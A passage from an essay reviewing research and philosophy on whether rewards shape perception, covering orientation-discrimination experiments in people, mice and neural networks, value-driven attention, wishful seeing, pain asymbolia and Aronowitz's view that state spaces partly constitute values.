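Their experiments with people addressed the second problem. Participants saw two striped patches and chose the one closer to diagonal. In the accuracy condition, a correct choice paid 15 Swiss francs and a wrong one paid nothing. In the reward condition, the payment rose from 1 franc for choosing a horizontal or vertical patch to 46 francs for choosing a perfectly diagonal one. Average earnings and the mix of orientations were almost the same in both conditions, with horizontal and vertical patches about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones. With that mix, the accuracy rule gives horizontal and vertical orientations about 11 times the precision of diagonals, and the reward rule gives them about 5 times. People paid by value should therefore get better at judging diagonals and slightly worse at judging other orientations.

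In the first experiment, 25 people trained in both conditions on different days. As predicted, accuracy on diagonal patches improved more under the reward condition. The effect was small, an estimated 1.46 percentage points (error 0.65) per unit of diagonality on the scale of the analysis. Overall, people were right about 77% of the time. When Schaffner and colleagues fitted their formula to the choices, overall capacity k did not change in the reward condition, but q fell by 0.29, ending 0.38 lower (error 0.14) than in the accuracy condition. This difference is in the predicted direction, but full adaptation would have produced a gap of 0.67.

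These choices could have changed because people decided differently, even if they saw the patches the same way. So before and after training, participants also did a task that didn't involve choosing a diagonal patch. They saw one patch and rotated another to match it. After reward training, their matches became more consistent for diagonal patches and less consistent for horizontal and vertical ones, whereas a general improvement from practice would have made matches more consistent at every orientation. Accuracy training didn't produce this trade-off.

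In the second experiment, 61 people each trained in one condition, with patches shown in only two of four places on the screen. The trade-off appeared only after reward training and only in the trained places. Early visual areas are laid out as maps of the visual field, so Schaffner and colleagues concluded that the change happens in those areas. The evidence for the matching results is modest. Each of the main comparisons gave a probability of about 96% that the effect went in the predicted direction, and the comparisons share some data.

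### Keeping the old encoder

Schaffner and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on the same task, so they could examine the encoder and replace one part at a time. Each network passed two images through an encoder with limited capacity, and a second part used the result to choose between them. Although the training objective did not include reproducing the images, networks trained for reward encoded diagonals more precisely, and horizontal and vertical patches less precisely, than networks trained for accuracy.

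The researchers then took an accuracy-trained network, froze its encoder and retrained only the decision part for reward. The network still worked but earned less reward than one trained for reward from the start. Enlarging the decision part did not help, because no later computation can recover information that the encoder has discarded. When the researchers retrained the encoder too, the deficit disappeared and the encoder moved to the reward-based code. The researchers matched the networks for accuracy, so a difference in overall skill does not explain the result.

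This is almost exactly the swap test, and the network passes it. An engineer can give the old perceptual system new values and get a working agent, but not the best agent for those values with that capacity. Perception in the best agent fails the change test. A code that depends only on the frequencies of stimuli, such as the accuracy rule with q = 2, could in principle pass the learning test, since an agent can learn frequencies without any reward. But an agent using that code would also fall short of the best agent with that capacity whenever some errors mattered more than others.

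### Mice with opposite rewards

One weakness of the human experiment is that diagonal patches were both the best paid and the rarest. Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Rational inattention in mice*, separated reward from rarity by reversing the rewards. Seven mice saw two striped patches and turned a wheel to select the more vertical one, earning milkshake only if they chose correctly. Horizontal patches were always more common. In one condition, every correct choice earned the same amount; in another, more vertical patches earned more; and in a third, more horizontal patches did. The more vertical patch was always the correct choice, so in the third condition the mice had to pass over the patch assigned the larger reward.

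Each mouse performed between 20 and 50 sessions in each condition, and the milkshake itself was the only cue to the rewards. Precision for near-vertical patches was highest when vertical was rewarded more, lowest when horizontal was rewarded more, and intermediate when the rewards were equal. Precision for near-horizontal patches showed the opposite pattern. A model with the best distribution of precision for each condition explained the mice's choices better than one with uniform precision. The same shifts appeared when the researchers fitted a version that left the distribution free, so the shifts did not come from assuming that the mice behaved optimally. In simulations with the mice's estimated limits, using the best distribution for the wrong condition reduced the reward by around 10 to 20%.

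Contrary to standard efficient coding, the mice had more precision near vertical in every condition, although vertical patches were rare. Grujic and colleagues attribute this to noise in later stages, such as uncertainty about the rule. When later noise is high, extra precision at the common end of the range does little to improve choices. The best code therefore depends on the agent's other limitations as well as on its rewards and the frequency of stimuli.

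### Altered senses or altered decisions

Grujic and colleagues did not record sensory neurons, and choices alone cannot show where in the brain a change occurred. Their model distinguishes sensory noise from decision noise, and it gave a sensible result when they applied it to arousal. Wide pupils before a trial were associated with more decision noise but no change in sensory precision. But the model assumes that decision noise is the same for every orientation. If a mouse's later circuits processed vertical patches with less noise because those patches earned larger rewards, the difference would appear in the model as lower sensory noise.

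People gained nothing by favouring diagonals in the human matching task, which makes a purely strategic explanation less likely. But a later stage of processing could learn to rely more heavily on signals from the trained places and continue to do so in the matching task. The result would look the same as a change in the early visual map.

Schaffner and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in brain scans from *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021). In that study, thirty volunteers imagined escaping from a desert island by using 120 objects either to light a fire or to anchor a boat. Objects that look alike can differ in usefulness. For example, a wooden chair burns and a metal one doesn't. The original analysis looked for brain regions where equally useful objects produced similar patterns of activity.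 Castegnetti and colleagues emphasised regions at the front of the brain and contrasted them with the sensory cortices, although they also found such patterns in some higher visual regions. Schaffner and colleagues examined the same maps and also found the patterns at earlier stages of processing, in an area involved in recognising objects and in early visual cortex. The supplement to *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* places the effect in early visual cortex mainly in V2 and V3, the areas just after the primary visual cortex.

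Attention might account for part of this. Castegnetti and colleagues found that overall activity in visual areas also rose with an object's price and with its usefulness for the other goal. They suggest that objects valuable for any purpose captured the volunteers' attention. However, the finer patterns of activity matched only usefulness for the current goal, which counts against this explanation. Schaffner and colleagues accept that the scans do not test their formula, and that early visual areas may represent an object's objective features as well as its usefulness.

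Recordings from neurons give stronger evidence that learning a task changes early sensory coding. In *Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex*, Corbo, Caglar and colleagues (2026) imaged populations of neurons in mice that had learned to respond to one orientation and withhold a response to another. The activity patterns for each orientation were more compact than in untrained mice from the earliest response onwards, and the two sets of patterns moved further apart during the trial. The early difference is hard to attribute to a decision the mouse had not yet made. But the untrained mice only watched, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reward from the effects of practice or engagement with the task.

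Two other results show that perception can depend on the task even when the size of rewards doesn't change. In *Dynamic categorization rules alter representations in human visual cortex*, Henderson and colleagues asked people to sort the same shapes by different rules. Activity in visual cortex distinguished shapes more clearly when the current rule put them in different categories. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* reports that people's sense of number gets less precise as the range of possible numbers widens, at a rate that depends on the task. If the range becomes four times as wide, imprecision doubles when people estimate a number and increases by a factor of about 2.8 when they compare numbers. An observer who maximises expected reward minus a penalty for neural activity would show both rates.

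The changes need not be permanent. In *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation*, Młynarski and Tkačik (2022) built a model of visual cortex in which later stages continually adjust the sensitivity of 512 model neurons. When the task concerned one region of an image, the model turned down the neurons that encoded the rest, which reduced neural activity while preserving detail in the relevant region. A brain that works like this could change its goals and sensory codes together without relearning what the features look like, but its perception at any moment would still fail the change test.

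Early sensory coding therefore probably adapts to what an animal has to do. Evidence for the narrower claim, that the size of a reward alters sensory precision, still comes mostly from behaviour and from models used to infer what the senses are doing.

### Precision does not say what is good

Even if rewards sharpen an agent's senses, the agent doesn't necessarily perceive value. A person trained in the reward condition may see a stripe's 40-degree tilt more exactly than before. The payment explains the added exactness, but neutral words can still describe what the person sees. This kind of perception fails the change test but passes the description test.

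Precision also depends on how much reward an observer loses by confusing two stimuli, which can be very different from how valuable the stimuli are. Schaffner and colleagues give the example of salt in food, where too little and too much are both harmful. They calculated the best code for a quantity whose reward peaks in the middle of its range and found that precision dips near the peak, so the most valuable stimuli are not the most precisely perceived. Two nearly ideal amounts of salt are almost equally good, so confusing them loses almost no reward.

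The formula behind the human experiment does not depend on which end of the scale is better. If the experimenters had paid most for horizontal patches and asked people to choose those, each confusion would have cost the same as it did in the actual experiment, and the formula would have predicted the same shift of precision towards diagonals. If all orientations had been equally common, it would have predicted no shift. The mice are different because a wrong choice lost them the whole reward, so they lost the most from errors where the rewards were largest.

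Schaffner and colleagues suggest that with an efficient sensory code, later circuits don't have to keep computing rewards, because the code already contains that information. This seems too strong, since in their own salt example a later stage still has to store the ideal amount and prefer whatever is closest to it. Sensory precision can make that comparison more reliable, but it does not supply the preference.

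The food robot's single bit is a harder case because it is on exactly when a mushroom is worth picking. While the reward stays the same, nothing in the robot's behaviour shows whether the bit represents edibility or worth. Reversing the rewards, as for the campsite job, would settle the question, because the bit would still be on for edible mushrooms but the robot would now need to pick the inedible ones.

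## What reward changes in human perception

Psychologists have run experiments on people that are similar to reversing the robot's reward. They teach a person that a colour signals a reward, change the reward, and check whether the person still notices that colour first. Other psychologists test whether people see things they want as bigger or closer. The evidence is fairly clear that reward affects what people notice, but much less clear that wanting something changes how it looks. Philosophers disagree about whether goodness and badness can be part of what a person perceives.

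### A colour that no longer pays

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, reported that things people have learned to associate with reward draw their attention against their will. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* describes the procedure. In a training phase, people searched a display of coloured circles for a red or green one and reported the direction of the line inside it. One colour usually earned a large reward and the other a small one. The rewards then stopped, and people had to find the one odd shape in a display, regardless of colour. They took longer to find it when another shape had the colour that had usually earned the large reward.

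The training had made people search for those colours, so they might have kept searching for them out of habit. Mike Le Pelley and colleagues designed a version that rules this out. People search for a diamond, while the colour of another shape, which is never the target, shows how much a correct answer will earn. In some versions, looking at the coloured shape cancels the reward, but people still look more often at the colour that signals the larger reward, so they lose larger rewards.

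Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2024), in *On the reliability of value-modulated attentional capture*, repeated the experiment online with 182 students. For 288 trials, one colour meant that points counted tenfold. Students took an average of 713 milliseconds to respond when that colour was present and 699 when the low-reward colour was. The researchers then told them that there were no more points to win and ran another 288 trials. The difference shrank only from 14 milliseconds to 12, and it showed no clear decline during those trials. The old reward still slowed students down, but they made about as many mistakes with one colour as with the other.

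A short test can show that reward captures attention in a group, but it is a poor guide to whose attention it captures most. Garre-Frutos and colleagues analysed their data in 288 ways, varying choices such as which trials to drop and whether to use means or medians. Each time, they split every student's trials at random into two halves and checked whether the halves gave similar scores. For the phase without rewards, agreement ranged from 0 to 0.77 (1 would be perfect), and only 7% of the analyses reached 0.7, a common minimum for comparing individuals. Using more trials improved agreement the most.

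### Learning the bias and losing it

The students in the 2024 experiment were told from the start which colour paid more. Garre-Frutos, Lupiáñez and Vadillo (2025), in *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness*, left out this instruction, and the effect almost disappeared. Among 82 people who were not told the rule, the high-paying colour slowed responses by only 1.4 milliseconds, indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, it slowed people who knew the rule by 14.7 milliseconds and people who didn't by 3.9, also indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then combined 59 comparisons from experiments of this kind. The standardised effect was 0.51 overall but only 0.17 in experiments that did not explain the rule, and a Bayesian analysis of those experiments favoured no effect.

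Knowing the rule might matter because it makes people pay attention to colour. Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues tested this in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (2026). They told nobody about the rule, but occasionally asked one group to name the colour of the shape they had just seen and the other group to say which side it had been on. The high-paying colour slowed the first group by 10.4 milliseconds and the second by 1.2, although the groups did not differ detectably in how much they knew about the link between colour and reward. People who knew more about the link showed a larger effect, but this did not explain the difference between the groups.

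These results suggest that, at least in this task, people must pick out colour as a feature worth tracking before reward can give one colour priority over another. This counts against the simple idea that reward alters how people process whatever is in view.

Researchers disagree about how long the bias lasts. *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent* (Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht, 2023) cites a report that it survived for nine months without further rewards. In the paper's own five experiments, people trained on 800 trials and were tested a week later. When they still had to search for the trained colours, they found the previously rewarded one faster. When the colours had become irrelevant, the rewarded one distracted people in only one of the four experiments, where the target was a conspicuous odd shape and some displays contained neither trained colour.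 Wherever the old reward had an effect, the effect faded during the test. The paper also lists 22 earlier studies, 18 of which used a conspicuous target. Much of the evidence for a lasting bias therefore comes from a narrow range of tasks.

Other results are similarly mixed. *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011) found that reward made a conspicuous distractor more distracting, but this extra effect wore off over several hundred trials. *Distraction driven by reward history* (De Cesarei, Mastria and Codispoti, 2026) tested 69 people and found that rewarded colours did not slow responses overall. They did so only when the distractor on the previous trial had been an unrewarded colour. Most participants had earned only symbolic money, though there was no sign that this mattered. The bias is probably real, but it is small and depends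 a good deal on the task.

### Changing what the reward is worth

To test whether attention follows a reward's current value, an experiment can keep a colour's meaning fixed and change the value of what it signals. Stopping the reward does not settle the question, because people may just be slow to unlearn what the colour used to signal. Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024), in *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, used colours to signal fruits that were worth money. A blue circle might mean that a person could win a lemon on that trial, and an orange one a banana. One fruit was worth 500 points and the other 10, and the points were converted to money at the end. To win the fruit, people had to look quickly at a grey diamond, and they lost it if they looked at the coloured circle first.

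After 384 training trials, the researchers announced new values and checked that everyone had understood them. Blue still meant a lemon and orange a banana. Some participants still saw which fruit they had won each time, while others saw only that they had won something.

| New values | People told the new values | People told the new values who also saw each fruit they won |
|---|---|---|
| Both fruits worth 10 | Still looked more at the colour that used to mean 500 | Same |
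| Both fruits worth 500 | Still looked more at the colour that used to mean 500 | Same |
| Values swapped | No clear preference | Looked more at the colour that now meant 500 |

Whether attention responds to what people are told, or to new experience, therefore seems to depend on how the values change. When both fruits became equally valuable, 106 people knew the new values and most could also say which colour meant which fruit, but neither this knowledge nor further experience removed the old bias. When the values were swapped, telling people was enough to remove the bias, and experience reversed it. The evidence for the swap is weaker, because over all trials the reversal fell just short of statistical significance, as did the difference between people told of a swap and people whose values had stayed the same. Both were significant for the fastest eye movements, which people have the least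 time to control.

Le and colleagues suggest that redirecting attention takes effort, and that people make the effort only when one fruit is worth more than the other. This explanation fits the table, but if people were making the effort to earn more, it backfired. Participants lost the fruit when they looked at a coloured circle, so after the swap a person with the old bias would have lost 10-point fruits more often than 500-point ones. The people whose attention followed the new values lost 500-point fruits more often.

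The experiment also shows a problem with the change test. People in the first two rows of the table pass the literal version, but their pattern of looking stayed the same only because it still followed their old values. Blue had been the valuable colour for some of them and orange for others. Once both fruits were worth 10 points, they all had the same reason to care about each colour, yet they still tended to look at different ones. A good version of the test should also compare people whose values now agree but used to differ. Attention fails that version, and it also fails the literal version when the values swap.

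For the swap test, the result resembles a robot that gets a new reward but keeps its old camera controller. People can state their new values and act on them, but may keep looking at what they used to value. Old values may also persist in their categories. None of this means that blue looks different to someone who has learned to value it. Like the controllers whose costs affected which readings they received, these people collect different observations but may still interpret any given observation in the same way.

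### Seeing what one wants to see

Values may also change what people take to be in front of them. In 1947, Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman asked ten-year-olds to adjust a circle of light to match the size of a coin. The children made the circle larger for coins than for cardboard discs of the same size, and poor children overestimated the coins more than rich children did. Bruner and Goodman concluded that people's values and needs help to organise their perception. If they were right, values can make people see things inaccurately as well as direct their attention. But when Carter and Schooler repeated the study two years later, poor children gave larger estimates than rich ones mainly when they judged the coins from memory.

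Psychologists call the supposed effect of desire on vision *wishful seeing*. *Fading boundaries between the physical and the social world* summarises several experiments on it, the best known by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning. In one, 63 people saw a figure that could be the letter B or the number 13. One reading would get them a pleasant drink and the other an unpleasant one, and they tended to report the reading that would get them the pleasant drink. Another 43 people did much the same with a drawing that could be a horse or a seal. In a third experiment, 90 people either ate a salty snack or drank water, then estimated their distance from a bottle of water. Those made thirsty by the snack gave shorter estimates.

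One result in the same summary does not fit this pattern. Eighteen people judged the size and distance of a target resting on various objects. They judged it closer and larger on toy rats, which were chosen to be unpleasant, than on toy squirrels, which were chosen to be pleasant. If things look closer because people want them, the target should have looked closer on the squirrels. Perhaps anything that matters looks closer, whether good or bad, but an experiment with 18 people is weak support for either idea.

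The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1999 that early vision, which works out shapes and surfaces from the light reaching the eyes, has no access to what a person believes or wants. His most familiar evidence comes from illusions in which two lines of equal length can still look unequal after a person has measured them. On his account, beliefs and desires can direct attention before early vision and influence what a person decides the object is afterwards, but they cannot affect the processing in between.

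Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed the experimental literature in 2016 and concluded that nobody had shown a genuine effect of belief or desire on what people see. Their conclusion does not seem to have become the standard view. *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons* describes the dominant position in psychology as holding that perception is both selective and biased. But Firestone and Scholl's objections are specific enough to check against particular experiments.

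One objection is response bias. A person who is unsure whether a figure is a B or a 13 may just give the answer that pays. Balcetis and Dunning tried to avoid this by recording which of two labels people glanced at first, since a first glance is harder to fake than an answer. Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model instead. They showed people mixtures of a face and a landscape and paid them for correctly saying which was stronger. People could also win money if the picture was mostly of one kind, whatever they answered, and their answers leaned towards that kind. In the model, part of this bias came from a readiness to give that answer before the picture appeared, and part from a faster build-up of evidence for it. A faster build-up seems more like a change in perception, but it would also occur if people looked harder for signs of that kind of picture, such as parts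 of a face.

Another objection is that participants may guess what the experimenter expects and answer accordingly. In some experiments, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. When Frank Durgin and colleagues used a cover story, telling participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity, the difference disappeared. Some experiments are less vulnerable. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes an experiment on people's warmth towards their own group. Hints about the hypothesis raised from 31% to 60% the share of participants who thought the researchers expected more warmth, but the researchers found no evidence that such hints changed the attitudes people reported. This is somewhat reassuring about online surveys, but it is little evidence about whether the experimenter's expectations affect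 how far away a thirsty person in a laboratory judges a bottle of water to be.

Firestone and Scholl also devised a test that they named after the painter El Greco. His figures are oddly elongated, which some people have attributed to an eye defect that stretched everything he saw. Such a defect would also have stretched his view of the canvas, so the two distortions would have cancelled out. They applied the same reasoning to a finding that people holding a wide rod judge a doorway-like gap to be narrower. In the original experiment, people showed their estimate on a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl instead had participants adjust a second gap to match the first. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have affected both gaps equally and left the match correct. Participants still made the second gap too narrow, so the rod had probably changed their answers rather than their vision.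 This objection doesn't apply to the coin study, because people matched the coin to a circle of light, which is not money, so a distortion of the coin would not cancel out.

The objection about attention depends on what one counts as perception. Firestone and Scholl compare a shift of attention to turning one's head, which changes what one sees in an uninteresting way. Bergqvist and Cowan's definition of cognitive penetration also excludes such shifts. But attention can change the visual system's summary of an image even when the image on the retina stays the same. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, describes recordings from neurons in monkeys' V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. When two objects fall within the region that such a neuron responds to, it normally fires at about the average of its rates for each object alone. If the monkey attends to one of them, the neuron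 fires almost as if the other were absent. Attention can therefore make a state representation fail the change test without any cognitive penetration, and without anyone seeing something false.

Among the findings on wishful seeing, those about size and distance are the weakest. They rely on reported estimates, which judgement and guesswork can easily influence, and their results are inconsistent. The findings about ambiguous pictures are stronger, but they show desire selecting between two readings that the picture already supports, possibly by directing attention. There is also better evidence that people see stripe orientations more precisely when those orientations earn higher rewards, but this does not show that people see what they hope to see. Overall, there is good evidence that values affect which truths a person registers, but little that they make a clearly visible object look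 different from how it is.

### Whether value is itself perceived

People might perceive a thing's value even if wanting it never distorts how its shape or size looks to them. On this view, an experience can present an act as kind, and is inaccurate if the act is not kind. Bergqvist and Cowan point out that a person can see a kind act without the experience presenting it as kind. Most philosophers have taken vision to present only things like colour, shape and movement, so the claim needs an argument. The way people talk is weak evidence for it, because "I could hear her demeaning tone" might just report a quick judgement about a sound.

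Bergqvist and Cowan think *contrast arguments* are more promising. These arguments are based on what explains the difference between two experiences of the same scene. Milona, in *On the Epistemological Significance of Value Perception*, describes a botanist and a lay person walking through a forest. The same light reaches their eyes, but the forest presumably looks different to the botanist, who sees kinds of plant where the other sees foliage. If so, experience can present more than colours and shapes. Milona then describes a customer in a bar who watches a drunk man slap his wife after she asks him to stop drinking. Someone with no moral sense could see the same movements but would presumably experience the scene differently. Defenders of value perception say the customer's experience presents the act as wrong.

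Opponents can accept the contrast and explain it in other ways. The customer may attend to the woman's face, feel anger, or judge the act wrong so quickly that the judgement seems to be part of seeing it. Learned association may also contribute. In the experiments on attention, people learned to look at a colour because it brought rewards, and they often did so within a fraction of a second and against their own interests. Nothing in those experiments suggests that the colour looked good to them, so a fast, involuntary response to something valuable does not by itself show that a person perceives its value.

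Tastes, smells and pains make a better case for perceived value than visual examples do. *On the Very Idea of Valenced Perception* (Jacobson, 2023) examines the idea that such experiences are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. On the prevailing view of pain, a person who jams a finger has an experience that has a location and an intensity and also feels bad. On this view, fear, annoyance and the wish that the pain would stop are further reactions, and the badness of the pain gives the person a reason to pull the hand away even without them. Jacobson argues that drinking vinegar or smelling something rotten is similar, and can feel worse than many pains. If pain is unpleasant in itself, these experiences seem to be too.

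Vision is the hardest sense to fit into this account, since looking at a coffee mug does not seem to feel like anything in particular. Jacobson cites research on "micro-valences", slight preferences that people have even for everyday objects. People's choices of which objects they would like to keep correlate strongly with how pleasant they say the objects are. The researchers conclude that people perceive an object's valence automatically, much as they perceive its shape. The correlation alone does not establish this, because people would make the same choices if they perceived the mug neutrally and then quickly evaluated it. Jacobson also points to behavioural and brain evidence that ties valence more closely to perception, and accepts that the case for vision has to rest on such evidence rather than on introspection.

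A serious difficulty for the idea that pleasantness is part of perception is that it varies so much. One person loves the taste of aubergine and another cannot stand it, and the same person's reaction can change over time. If the sensory taste is the same in each case, its pleasantness looks like an addition to the perception. Jacobson replies that valence may be a dimension along which an experience varies. Two reds, for example, can have the same hue and differ in vividness, but every red has some degree of vividness as part of it. Similarly, two experiences of aubergine might share their sensory qualities and differ in valence, even though valence is part of each.

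If Jacobson's model is right, such experiences fail the description test, since a full, neutral description of the sensory qualities would leave out how good or bad the taste is. The result of the change test would depend on what one measures, because when a person's tastes change, the sensory qualities could stay the same but the experience as a whole would change. The engineer's question would remain open, since two dimensions of one experience may still depend on different mechanisms, and an engineer might be able to alter one without the other.

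Milona argues that whether people literally see or hear value hardly matters to their knowledge of it. Much of what people know about right and wrong concerns situations they have only imagined or read about. The customer could have read about the slap in a newspaper and been just as justified in thinking it wrong, so seeing wrongness cannot be the source of all such knowledge. It is probably not an independent source either. If people do come to see acts as wrong, it is probably because they first learned to evaluate acts in other ways, such as by reflecting on imagined cases, just as the botanist had to study plants. Those other abilities could justify the belief that an act is wrong whether or not they also changed how the act looks.

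Milona allows that desires and emotions may differ from trained perception of wrongness. If fear presents a dog as dangerous, or a desire presents a drink as good, these states might give people their first evidence about value instead of passing on what they had already worked out. This difference matters for whether values can be separated from perception. When people learn to see wrongness, their ability to evaluate comes from elsewhere, so valuation could have started as a distinct process that later changed perception. But the badness of an unpleasant pain appears to come with the sensation, not from an earlier valuation.

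### Pain that people do not mind

Pain asymbolia, a rare condition usually caused by brain damage, seems to separate the perception of a pain from its badness. Patients can recognise a pinprick as painful and say where it is and how strong. But they do not pull away properly or seem distressed, and some smile or laugh.

Nikola Grahek and David Bain have defended what Jacobson calls the standard interpretation, on which these patients have pains that are not unpleasant and perceive the injury without the usual negative valence. This resembles half of a swap test, since the damage removes a form of valuation and leaves perception working, but nothing replaces what is lost. The standard interpretation is less damaging to Jacobson's model than it first appears. Grey is a shade with no vividness, and a pain might likewise have a valence of zero and still be the kind of experience that can vary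 in valence. But this defence gives up the claim that every pain has to hurt.

Colin Klein, who regards pain as a command to protect part of the body, interprets asymbolia differently. Patients with the condition often also fail to react to painless threats, such as someone pretending to hit them. Klein infers that they have stopped caring about their bodies in general. Their pains may then be much like anyone else's, but they lack the concern that normally makes a person act on pain. If so, asymbolia shows that people can be indifferent to pain, but not that a pain can lose whatever is bad about it. The patients' indifference to threats supports Klein's interpretation, since a defect confined to pain would not explain it. It does not rule out the standard interpretation, because someone who no longer cares about their body may for that reason no longer find pain unpleasant.

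One could also deny that these patients feel pain at all. Perhaps they feel a pressure or a sting that is similar enough to pain that they use the word. This preserves the principle that all pain hurts, but makes it a point about the word "pain". The patients no longer mind the needle, but they can still tell where it went in and how hard it pressed. That ability is perception of the body, whether or not what they feel is called pain.

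All these readings rely on a few patients, whose damage differs and whose reports are hard to check. The patients had ordinary pain for most of their lives before the damage, so they may have learned to locate and compare injuries partly because injuries used to hurt. Their condition therefore does not settle the learning test. That would require someone who had never minded pain and could still tell one injury from another.

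## Whether the way an agent divides up possibilities is part of its values

In the experiments on attention, people went on looking at a colour after it had stopped paying more than the other. Old values might similarly persist in the questions people ask when they plan. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) imagines a woman, Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept its laws. Masha later became an atheist, and her feelings and choices now fit a secular life. But she still counts days from sunset rather than midnight, sets the Sabbath apart from the rest of the week, and plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?", a division that comes from the religious rule against mixing the two.

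Aronowitz argues that Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values, because they remain in the way she divides up her options. Most people would probably say instead that she has new values and some old habits of thought. If Aronowitz is right, an engineer who replaced an agent's reward would leave some of its values in place, because they would be in its description of the world.

Aronowitz calls such a division a *state space*, meaning the set of coarse categories of situations and actions that an agent uses to plan. Two friends playing noughts and crosses can have different state spaces. An experienced player may think in terms of the board and the score so far, while a beginner also watches for a wince when the other player notices a mistake. An agent can also have a concept that isn't in its state space. Masha knows what spicy food is, but if she never considers whether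 she wants something spicy or mild, she may choose a different lunch from someone with the same tastes who does.

### Robots in a hedge maze

Aronowitz accepts that in some agents the state space is no part of their values, and describes a family of robots to show why. All of them work in hedge mazes. One finds its way out, one trims the hedges, and one clears obstacles from the paths. Their designer fixes each robot's reward first, then picks the state space with the highest *value of representation*:

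VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here c is a candidate state space, π_c is the best plan the robot can make with it, U is the expected utility of following that plan, and C is the cost of the computation. Suppose the designer has three candidates, with these costs and results:

| State space | Cost | Walker's plan earns | Walker's VOR | Trimmer's plan earns | Trimmer's VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | 1 | 20 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
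| Floor plan and hedge heights | 3 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| Full three-dimensional scene | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The walker's state space should contain the floor plan, and the trimmer's should also include the heights. An observer who found heights in a robot's state space, and knew the drawbacks of including them, could infer that the robot's job was not simply to walk out. Aronowitz calls this *latent* information about value. But the observer could learn the same thing from the reward, because the designer derived the state space from it. Aronowitz therefore considers it uncontroversial that these robots' values are found only in their rewards.

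The table also shows why the argument does not apply to ideal agents. If computation were unlimited, the full scene would serve both robots as well as any other state space. Aronowitz notes that the choice of state space also makes no difference to an act's value in Jeffrey's theory, which is partition invariant. The argument concerns agents with limited computation whose state spaces have a history of their own.

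### Divisions that current rewards do not explain

The argument about people starts with two premises. The first, *informational divergence*, is that a person's state space carries information about their values that cannot be inferred from their current rewards. The second, *causal divergence*, is that this information has intelligible causes in the person's history and surroundings. The second premise is needed to exclude accidents, such as someone choosing between two equally useful state spaces by reciting a nursery rhyme. Knowing the rhyme would help predict the choice but would provide no information about the person's values.

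The evidence comes mainly from research on how people break up a stream of experience into events. In a typical experiment, people watch a film and press a key whenever a new event begins. These boundaries affect memory. A cue helps people remember something from the same event more than something across a boundary, even when the time between them is the same. People largely agree about where the boundaries fall, but cultures differ. Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim found that French speakers tended to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, and German speakers did not. French speakers tend to use a new verb at such a point, while German speakers often describe the whole movement with one verb.

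This supports the claim that people's divisions have sources other than current reward. It is weaker evidence that the divisions contain information about values, because a French speaker who marks a turn does not necessarily care about turning. Masha's case is the right kind of example, but it is imaginary, and Aronowitz could not find any study of whether past values survive in people's present state spaces. The argument that they do relies on findings that people store event boundaries and that stored memories do not always update quickly with new information. The attention experiments give some indirect support, since they show that past rewards affect what people look at, but they do not show that past rewards affect how people categorise it.

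There is also a reason to expect a lag in any agent with limited resources. Suppose the trimming robot gets the walker's job, where it would earn a net 17 per maze if it kept the hedge heights and 19 if it switched to the floor plan. If switching and translating everything it has learned would take 10 off its earnings, it would need five mazes to make up the loss. A robot that expects to change jobs again soon should keep its old categories. Aronowitz adds that rapid adjustment is risky, because values and categories would keep changing each other and errors could build up.

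Aronowitz next rejects *mere reflection*, the view that a state space can be evidence of values without being part of them. Aronowitz accepts this view for the maze robots because their reward causes the state space and, together with the context, is as good a guide to it as anything could be. Neither is true of people, and Aronowitz concludes that the best explanation is *partial constitution*, the view that the state space is part of what makes up a person's values, along with explicit rewards.

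But even if Masha's categories do not reflect her current rewards, they may reflect her former ones. The reassigned trimmer raises the same problem. Its state space diverges from its present reward for an intelligible historical reason, so it seems to meet both of Aronowitz's premises. Yet it is odd to say that a robot that never trims anything still partly values trimming. The argument needs further reasons to show that state spaces are part of valuing.

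One of Aronowitz's arguments is that caring about something consists partly in attending to it, which requires drawing the right distinctions. In another of the paper's examples, Hamza always picks the option that he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes and chooses double, which are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but does not think to compare windows by whether they have one. If Hamza regularly fails to use categories that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about them, whereas the usual view is that he values them fully but plans badly. People do criticise one another for such failures. If someone claims to care about a friend's nut allergy but never thinks of it when choosing a restaurant, the friend may reasonably doubt that they care very much.

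Another reason is that partial constitution explains how people could learn new values. Zaid does not care about birds, but his brother does, and Zaid spends so much time with him that he starts to plan using his brother's categories. On the usual view, those categories are a mistake for someone with Zaid's goals. On Aronowitz's view, they give him some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better for one's values to be coherent. Aronowitz is unsure whether this verdict is intuitive, but defends it because it lets us use theories of rational choice to criticise values that are already consistent with one another.

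These reasons show that categories matter to whether someone cares, but a set of categories usually doesn't determine what the person is for or against. An ex-believer who deliberately eats cheeseburgers needs to tell meat from dairy just as much as a devout person. A robot rewarded for letting hedges grow tall needs to track their heights as much as one rewarded for cutting them. Aronowitz accepts a version of this point, noting that the same state space can be optimal for many different rewards. Some divisions do favor one side. If a person asks a friend whether they talked too much, and can imagine only "yes" and "no, but she's just being nice", neither answer is good. But the trouble here seems to come from a possibility the person has left out, and so from something like a mistaken belief.

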